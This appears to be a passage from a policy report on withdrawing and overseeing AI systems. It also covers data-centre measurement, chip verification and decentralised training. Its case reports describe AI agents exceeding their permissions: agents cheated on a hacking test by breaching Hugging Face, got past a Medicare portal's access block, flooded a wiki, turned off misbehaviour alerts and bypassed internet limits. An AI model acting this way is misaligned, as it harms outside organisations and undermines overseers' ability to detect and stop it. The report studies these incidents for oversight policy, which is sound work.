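OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its first attempt. This time it gave two weeks' notice and said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again. Users' attachment to the model had delayed its withdrawal but did not prevent it. Both attempts were OpenAI's own decision, so they are only indirect evidence of how users would respond if an authority wanted a model withdrawn for safety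 reasons. An authority would also have had to deal with a company that wanted to keep its customers.

The US government depended on Anthropic's Claude in a different way. The Defense Department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Most had to stop immediately, but the Defense Department and some others got six months to phase them out. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude in its strikes on Iran within hours of the order.

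The order soon reached the courts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related Pentagon decision that labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about a customer ending its use of a product, and no regulator was trying to correct a fault in Claude. The case still helps show how difficult withdrawal is, because the government had unusual authority over its own staff and strongly wanted to drop the supplier, yet allowed six months to do it. Some of that time may be normal when a large organisation changes suppliers.

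ChatGPT disappeared from Italy in a single day, compared with six months for removing Claude from military use. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy but was only four months old, and most of them could go back to whatever they had done before. The military had built Claude into classified networks, so replacing it meant approving and connecting another system. Few members of the public could see that use, let alone depend on it. Claude was hard to remove because a single organisation had built it deeply into its work, which can happen to a system with very few users.

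## Case reports: AI systems outside public use

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each acknowledged that AI systems under test or in training had broken into other organisations' computers. These systems were agents, models that carry out a task through a series of actions, such as running code or opening web pages. No member of the public was using them, but they could reach the internet, either because this was allowed or because the developer's restrictions failed.

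### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking a hacking test and looking for the answers. They also downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026).

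Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that the company told the public on 16 July and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events, but Hugging Face still could not tell which model was behind them.

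OpenAI did not know either until 20 July, when its investigators connected Hugging Face with unusual activity in OpenAI's own network that its security monitoring had flagged the day before. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company made its role public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began. Identifying the operator of a popular chatbot would not take that long.

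Some people at OpenAI had seen warning signs much earlier. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, staff opened a security incident, repaired what they had found and restarted the tests, but the leaders of that response did not realise how the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

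OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done.

Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own 91-page analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The observation in late May and the response on 5 July both came before that period, so the public depends on OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the tests sooner.

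### The Medicare statistics portal

Three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent got into a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a research question about government spending on medicines. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the site blocked access to some information and the agent found a way around the block. The site held statistics, not patients' records.

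A minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct the sequence, in Australian time:

- **19 June:** The agent entered the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach while reviewing old tests and training runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
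- **11 September:** Staff saw the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Staff confirmed the vulnerability, informed Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 24 September. OpenAI had notified the government 83 days after the breach in Australian time, or 84 days counting from 18 June, the American date that some reports use. OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of those days without telling Australia. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

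In October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have come forward sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Albanese said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Unlike Services Australia, the technology company Hugging Face caught its intruder.

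OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or other keys to a system). Officials repeated this in a briefing for their minister on 18 September. Ten days later OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Extracts from it in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) list credentials among the things the model had retrieved, so the officials had relied on wrong information from the developer.

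Telling the government also did not guarantee that the public would find out. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. An authority may want to keep an incident quiet, for example because it needs to finish repairs or is embarrassed to have missed the intruder.

### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and elsewhere

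On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the breaches went back to April and involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one internal model.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. A Ukrainian news report, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, describes this as the first known case of an AI leaving a controlled test and getting into real systems. Anthropic's breaches go back to April, so Google's was probably not the first to happen.

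Outsiders uncovered one of OpenAI's cases. In early September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The European Commission then confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when (Fortune, 2026). Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the EU code's reporting deadlines do not cover this kind of event.

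A system without users can leave public traces if it writes on public websites. Outside testers are another source of information. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the boundaries of a test.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They were the first reported under a new disclosure framework, according to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The Medicare breach was not among them, although OpenAI had recorded it at least five weeks earlier. The following week, the company disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Global News, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*).

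By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It said publicly that it was spending over $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 chips to search its old records for more incidents.

### The intervals beside those for public products

The table shows how long it took for the public to learn that a particular developer's system had caused each of the main incidents.

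| Developer | Start of incident | Developer's role became public | Days between | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 July | 21 July | 10 | The victim reported the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI later named itself |
| OpenAI (Medicare) | 19 June | 24 September | 97 | Australia's prime minister announced it after OpenAI had told officials |
| Anthropic | April | 30 July | 91–120 | Anthropic disclosed it |
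| Google | May | September | About 90–150 | Google confirmed it |

Three of the five problems with public products became known within ten days: the leak of chat titles from ChatGPT, the flattering GPT-4o update and the sexualised images from Grok. The other two, harm to teenagers who used Character.AI and harm to teenagers who used ChatGPT, stayed private for months. By comparison, one of the four problems with systems without users became known within ten days.

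The public-use form of the claim predicts this difference, but the evidence is very weak. If one quick public case had been slow and one slow isolated case had been quick, the proportions of quick cases would have been two in five for public systems and two in four for isolated ones, which slightly favours isolated systems. OpenAI is also responsible for two of the four isolated cases, so the table may reflect one company's habits in one difficult summer.

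OpenAI and the Australian government did not act especially slowly once they knew about the problems. OpenAI began stopping its active test runs on 19 July, the day of the alert. Services Australia took its portal offline five days after the email arrived. In the public cases, the first official acts came about two to 39 days after the first public sign of a problem. Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before any official knew about the problem.

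The harms also differ too much for a fair comparison. An intruder leaves records in a computer system, and the owner usually wants to know about the intrusion, whereas a teenager's conversations with a chatbot may look normal to everyone but the teenager. People might quickly discover a break-in caused by a public product but never discover harmful advice that a private one gave its few users. Someone would need cases of the same harm in both kinds of system to separate the effect of public use from the effect of the type of harm.

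The biggest problem is still that hidden systems are under-recorded. All four incidents in the table affected organisations outside the company, and those organisations could in principle notice or be warned. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had interfered with an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, and it listed no outside party as affected (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). The public knows about this incident only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

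The count also depends on how hard a company looks. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search earlier records, where it found the Medicare breach. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for similar cases involving the country's government and found none. A company that had not looked could truthfully say it knew of none, so a short list of incidents is reassuring only if the company explains how it compiled the list.

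### What people expected in 2025

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warned in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that some may never be released. A company can use such a system to automate its researchers' scarce and expensive work, which would help it build the next system sooner. The leading company could therefore increase its lead, and might then release less to the public to avoid helping its competitors.

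They concentrated on two dangers. A system that secretly pursues its own goals could help develop its successors without anyone noticing, and a company could gain enough power from its internal systems to threaten democratic institutions. They recommended that companies test systems for deception before using them internally, limit which employees may use them, set up an internal oversight board and inform relevant government agencies about the systems' capabilities. They also recommended that companies and governments prepare emergency plans together.

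The incidents of 2026 support the general warning better than the two specific scenarios. Internal systems caused trouble that the developer failed to notice in time. But OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack mainly to agents cheating on a test, not to a hidden plan to influence their successors. The break-ins also provide no evidence about whether a company could gain political power unseen.

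Kwon and Casper do not count a system still in development as internally deployed. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so by this definition OpenAI had not deployed them. Some of the worst known incidents may therefore fall outside rules that apply only to "internal use", even if separate duties to report serious incidents still cover them.

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that companies typically announce a leading capability about three to nine months after it first exists. He called this a guess and offered no data for it. If he is right, California's officials would receive one to three quarterly summaries of internal risks before the public heard about a new capability, provided that the company had started using it extensively.

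The gap concerns capabilities, so the 97 days in the Medicare case are not evidence for or against it. Kokotajlo expected companies to keep very advanced systems secret for longer, because they would fear public anger, faster competitors and being shut down. As an exception, he said that a developer would find it hard to hide such a system if training it required millions of interactions with customers, which favours the public-use form of the claim.

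### Isolation as a safeguard

Keeping a system away from the public means that fewer people can misuse it, run into its faults or come to depend on it. If the developer also cuts the system off from the internet, it cannot easily harm anyone else. When something goes wrong, the developer can shut the system down without taking a product away from customers.

The response to the Hugging Face attack supports the last point. OpenAI locked away the weights of the internal model that had led the attack, and it says the incident did not affect customer data or the availability of its products. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted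 outside tests of hacking ability and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Nobody outside the companies had built their work around an unfinished model. By contrast, GPT-4o's users persuaded OpenAI to bring it back within days of its removal, and the US Defense Department got six months to stop using Claude. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. It can follow that rule for an experiment, but it could hardly switch off ChatGPT for everyone each time an alert remained unexplained for half an hour.

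But a system with few ordinary users may still be hard to stop. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. If a company's engineers rely on a system that heavily, withdrawing it would disrupt the whole business. OpenAI says that even its pauses in training came at significant cost and delayed its research, and a company that fears losing its lead may not be willing to pause again.

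A pause also does not fix the underlying problem. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, an agent in training again got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Evidently the company could still stop its systems, but its earlier fixes had not been enough.

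Events in 2026 gave less support to the argument that isolated systems expose fewer people. Hugging Face and Services Australia had not chosen to use the AI systems that broke into their computers. The agents' internet access and weaker safeguards exposed both organizations. OpenAI had left out protections that it uses in its public products. In later trials of the same hacking test, it found that ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to break into computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, on a single test, but the size of the effect suggests that a model can be more dangerous when kept in-house if the developer relaxes its safeguards there.

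The known damage was still limited. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. By contrast, campaigners estimated that Grok had produced millions of sexualised images in 11 days. None of the break-ins reached people on that scale, which counts in favour of isolation, but there were too few of them to establish that internal systems do less harm overall.

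A developer could keep this advantage by containing a system properly, with no open route to the internet, full monitoring and someone authorised to stop it, while still letting inspectors in.

The companies decided on the pauses themselves, so the pauses are evidence of how easily a developer, rather than an authority, can stop an isolated system. Australia's government had a clear interest in the model that had entered its portal but did not know about the model for 83 days, and its officials are known to have switched off only the portal.

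## Measurements of large training: what can be seen, and what scattering changes

The Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal only because OpenAI disclosed it. Outsiders can much more easily observe the data centers where companies train such models, because they can measure the buildings from satellite pictures without asking the owners. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, does this systematically and publishes the results.

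### Finding a data centre and estimating its size

Epoch AI usually learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, according to its *Methodology*. If these sources name only a county, its researchers look through satellite images for freshly cleared land. They then check for cooling units with large fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation, which distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They also find sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data centre, they noticed one belonging to Amazon and another to Microsoft.

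Building permits add detail, as can air-quality permits. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup generators usually burn diesel, and the permit can list the number of generators and the power of each. Many local governments in the United States put these documents online.

Cooling equipment is a good guide to size because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's visible features, such as the number and width of its fans, predict how much heat it can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From this, Epoch's model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gives the flow of cooling water as 144,480 gallons a minute, which leads to almost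 the same answer:

- 144,480 gallons a minute ÷ 3 gallons a minute per "ton" of cooling = 48,160 tons
- 48,160 tons × 4,396 watts per ton = 211.7 MW

Epoch works out the IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing equipment, from the cooling capacity. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server's power, gives the number of chips. Epoch reports computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity.

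Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site listed at 500 MW would probably have between 360 and 700 MW. The test behind this error range was not fully independent, because Epoch had adjusted its cooling model using some of the same reference values. Individual errors can be much larger. When Epoch first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook one type of cooler for another and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

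Few outsiders can check the results against a rival estimate. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions a similar model by the research firm SemiAnalysis, but the firm sells it to companies rather than publishing it.

### Colossus 2

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated its IT power at about 946 MW, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows where the figure came from.

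Builders began clearing land in February 2025. By 8 September, images showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. A stock-market filing by SpaceX later described the first cluster at the site as about 110,000 chips with 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch takes to mean the power of the servers. The filing added a second cluster with 220 MW and a further expansion of over 400 MW. Epoch allows another 14% for other computing equipment:

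- 210 + 220 + 400 = 830 MW
- 830 MW × 1.14 = 946 MW

The headline figure therefore depends on the company's own filing. The images were used to check whether the expansion had happened by June 2026. The cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and the gas turbines about 900 MW. Even if the company had published nothing, outsiders could have come within about 10% of Epoch's figure.

An authority watching the site would also have had warning well before anyone could train a model there, because nearly eight months passed between the first land clearing and the start of the first cluster. No authority got that much notice in any of the case reports from public products or internal systems.

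The numbers go out of date quickly. In October 2026 a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 1,037 MW and overtook Colossus 2, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed it first in early November. By the end of that month Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, putting it back in first place.

### How much of the world's capacity outsiders have found

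Epoch AI opened its database of frontier data centers in November 2025. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* counted 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. The database now covers 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch estimates that they held 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because nobody knows exactly how much AI compute exists, and Epoch infers the total from chip sales.

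Many of the sites in the other half are probably ordinary data centres that nobody has added yet, rather than sites their owners have hidden. Epoch focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will reach about 100 MW, and it has covered the United States more thoroughly than other countries. The total is also growing. In September, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported 86 sites and 44% of world compute, so 13 more sites raised the share by only two percentage points.

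*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. The performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. About 75% of the performance in the data was in the United States and 15% in China. Because the data came from public information, these shares may understate countries whose companies publish less.

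Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its power capacity has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. Chips are becoming more efficient, but companies are adding them so fast that the largest sites still need more electricity each year. The sites most likely to train frontier models are therefore getting easier to see.

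### What a building does not reveal

Estimating a data centre's computing capacity from its power requires knowing which chips it holds. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records a revision on 6 November 2026 to Epoch's entry for a Huawei data centre in Wuhu, China. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch had assumed that the building held about 100,000 of one recent Huawei chip. It now thinks the site has a mixture, including older Huawei models and Nvidia's H20.

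Ownership can be just as uncertain. A week earlier, Epoch had changed the listed owner of the chips at another Chinese site from the data centre company VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)". Even when the owner is known, the users may not be, because AI companies often rent space in other companies' buildings on secret terms. Colossus 2 has at least three users: SpaceXAI, the programming-tool company Cursor, and Anthropic, which competes with SpaceXAI.

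The measurements do provide an upper limit on training. At 946 MW, Colossus 2 could in theory perform about 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second. If one developer used the whole site at 30% of that speed, the share Epoch has assumed for a similar site, it would pass the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in the American state laws in about 42 hours. In 100 days it could perform 5.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, enough to reach the threshold 57 times. An official who had only the satellite estimate would not know whether anyone had passed it.

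The building could be running a public chatbot, generating data for experiments or standing partly idle rather than training a model. From outside, a data centre that serves millions of users looks the same as one that runs a model only for a company's own staff. The compute form of the claim therefore works equally well for public and isolated systems, but an authority cannot use it to tell them apart.

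### Checking what the chips did

To find out what a data centre was used for, an inspector needs evidence from inside. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system that would let a developer prove how it trained a model without handing the model over. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on, in a form that an inspector can check later.
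2. The developer keeps enough information about each training run to show how it produced those weights.
3. Authorities track chips from the factory, so that nobody can collect a large number that inspectors don't know about.

An inspector would then examine a random sample of chips and compare their records with what the developer had declared. The sample can be small. If 1% of the chips had taken part in an undeclared run, an inspector who could recognise any such chip would find at least one in a sample of 300 95% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>).

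This would show how much compute went into a particular model, which the satellite estimate does not. It could also show what kind of training the developer carried out. Somebody would still have to test whether the finished model was dangerous.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) considers how countries that distrust each other might check such declarations. It describes six largely independent approaches. Some use security features built into the chips, some use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Using several approaches is safer than using one, since a hardware failure need not affect a whistleblower. But much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues expect countries to be able to verify an agreement eventually, but their work does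 not show that an authority could do so now.

### Undeclared sites and missing chips

Inspections of declared sites do not help with undeclared ones. We cannot use Epoch's data to estimate how likely outsiders are to find an undeclared site, because the data includes only sites that people have found. The likelihood must depend on size, and Epoch says that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and could add up to a significant amount of compute.

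Another approach is to count the chips that manufacturers sold and subtract those in known data centres. Epoch's coverage estimate does roughly this, but it is far too imprecise to reveal a single site. If 15.7 GW is 46% of the total, the world has about 34 GW of AI computing equipment, assuming similar efficiency everywhere. An unknown gigawatt site would be only 3% of that, much smaller than the uncertainty in the coverage estimate, which has a confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

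A proper register of chips would narrow the interval, but only if the chips stayed at their registered locations. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have evaded the rules. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 had been H100s, their combined capacity would have been about an eighth of Colossus 2's at 946 MW.

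Sastry and colleagues thought the chip supply chain was concentrated enough to monitor, but researchers studying one well-known route could not tell whether it had carried ten thousand chips or more than a hundred thousand. The width of that range matters more than its midpoint. Because chip production is concentrated, factories are a good place for governments to start a register of chips, but existing export controls have not produced a reliable one.

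### How separate sites can train one model

All these methods are used to find large sites, so they might be less useful for decentralised training, which spreads one run over computers at many separate sites.

In ordinary training, the chips combine their corrections to the weights after each batch of text before starting the next, so the links between them have to be extremely fast. A home internet connection is much too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek's V3. If the training sites could upload only 60 megabits a second, each exchange of corrections would take about eight days, and the run's roughly 235,000 exchanges would take some 5,000 years.

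The solution is for sites to exchange their results much less often. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different text. After a fixed number of steps, each site works out how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model and begin again. In symbols, if the shared weights are *θ* and site *r* ends the round with *θ<sub>r</sub>*, then

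*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* − *α* × average of (*θ* − *θ<sub>r</sub>*)

where *α* sets how far the shared model moves. When *α* is 1, the new model is simply the average of the sites' models. The inventors of the method let sites work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cut communication by a factor of 500.

Sites can also send less each time. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a training run in which each site divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each change sent took 14 bits (two for its size and 12 for its position), whereas sites would usually send every number in the block at 32 bits each. This shrank a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The site kept what it had not sent and added most of it to its next set of changes, so small changes could build up until they were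 large enough to send.

The sites exchanged changes after every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged everything at every step. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communication, so slow links hardly delayed that run.

### The largest runs so far

The rule of thumb for training compute is 6 × weights × fragments of training text. For Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion fragments, that comes to

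6 × (72 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The next table compares this with other decentralised runs and with xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run as of September 2025, which Epoch estimated used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Weights | Training text (fragments) | Sites | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 used | MMLU score |
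|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 at once | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 8,000 times as much | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Several, over the internet | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,700 times as much | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 participants in all | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1,000 times as much | 67.1% |
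| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single chips in five US data centres | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 760,000 times as much | Not reported |

Orion-100B has the most weights but used by far the least compute. *Orion-100B*, written by Cruz for the developer, Macrocosmos, describes the run as a demonstration that the company stopped after about two days because of the cost. Unlike in the other runs, each site held only one slice of the model and passed its results to the site with the next slice, so a participant needed one chip instead of a server with eight. This could let many more people take part. But the network averaged 9,000 fragments a second, and at that rate it would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

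Covenant-72B is the strongest evidence that the method can produce a useful model. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which got 65.6%, and lower on several other tests. Meta trained its model in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled comparison, and newer, better training text may explain part of Covenant's result. Llama 2 was also almost three years old by then. Clark (2026), in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, thought a model like Covenant-72B would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned in 2026.

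The other scores show that the technique does not guarantee a good model. Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, even though its training used more than half as much computation as Covenant-72B's.

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which is far too little equipment to detect in satellite images. But the developer, Covenant AI, announced the run, coordinated it through a public blockchain and published the finished weights. Anyone could join the run and so observe it. Lidin and colleagues counted the 70 participants from the blockchain's records, although these identify accounts, not people.

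An authority that wanted to stop such a run could have started with Cloudflare, whose commercial storage service the participants used to exchange their changes, or with the validator, a program that selected which participants' contributions to accept in each round. Finding and contacting every participant would have been much harder, because they could come and go freely. In terms of the five steps, outsiders could easily notice this run and identify its organiser, but nobody had a list of the machines' owners.

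### Is the gap closing?

In December 2025 Epoch calculated that the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year. A 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years, since 4<sup>5</sup> is 1,024. Epoch calculated five and a half years.

Epoch considers decentralised training at frontier scale technically feasible but does not expect it to happen, because it doubts that organisers can gather enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, lets people donate computer time to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days. The machines that mine Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money spent on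 AI equipment could support a run of about 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

Even a decentralised network on Bitcoin's scale would fall well short of frontier training runs if the trends continued. If frontier runs grew fivefold a year for five and a half years from 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, they would reach about 3.5 × 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, over a thousand times what such a network could manage. Cheaper chips would narrow that gap but not close it. Decentralised runs could catch up sooner if frontier growth slowed sharply.

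Adding sites also brings diminishing returns. Going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch extrapolates that a developer using 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as in a single data centre for the same quality. To match Grok 4's training compute in the time Covenant-72B took, organisers would need about 21,000 participants like Covenant's, even before allowing for this loss. Cruz puts the price of renting one of their servers at $50 an hour, so this would cost about $1 million an hour.

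Decentralised training runs are much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at which the EU presumes systemic risk. If decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would reach that level about a year after Covenant-72B and the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the American laws less than a year later. A project the size of Folding@home could pass the EU threshold without better hardware. Epoch concludes that, because of decentralised training, rules that rely on big data centres can reach only models above a certain size. Below that size, an authority would have to find the people who organise the training. Models of that size will also become more capable as developers learn to do more with less compute.

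### One company with several large sites

Companies also spread training runs across their own linked data centres, but this hardly affects detection. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these runs from community training over the internet, which has no central point of control. It notes that companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. Google did this with Gemini 2.5, using buildings close to each other, and Nvidia has tested training between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

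The main reason to scatter training is electricity, because few places can supply several gigawatts to one customer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a power station with spare capacity. The sites would exchange updates after every batch, as in ordinary training, through 4,800 km of dedicated optical fibre. A signal would cross the network in 24 milliseconds, and exchanging updates would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

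Companies could also combine large sites with the less frequent exchanges that volunteers use. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method where separate groups of chips train at their own pace while a central program merges their results. The models performed about as well as those from standard training, and training continued when the researchers deliberately caused hardware failures. This resilience gives companies a reason to split a run even if one site has enough power.

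The smallest site in Epoch's plan would have 300 MW of power, about as much as xAI's first Colossus data centre needed in early 2025. Satellites could find all 23 sites, and each would need permits and a very large power supply. One company would own them all, so an authority would know whom to question.

However, the measurements would be easier to misread, because someone who looked at each site separately might think that none of them could train a model as large as the one they train together. The American and European thresholds avoid this mistake because they count all the operations used to train a model, wherever the chips are. To apply them, an authority would need the company's records of which sites had worked together, since a picture of two data centres does not show whether they are training the same model.

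## Measurements of small and openly released models

Decentralised training is still far from the frontier, but someone who wants to run a powerful model on private machines can download one whose weights a company has published. The better these models are, and the smaller the machines that can run them, the more this weakens the compute form of the claim.

### How far open-weight models trail

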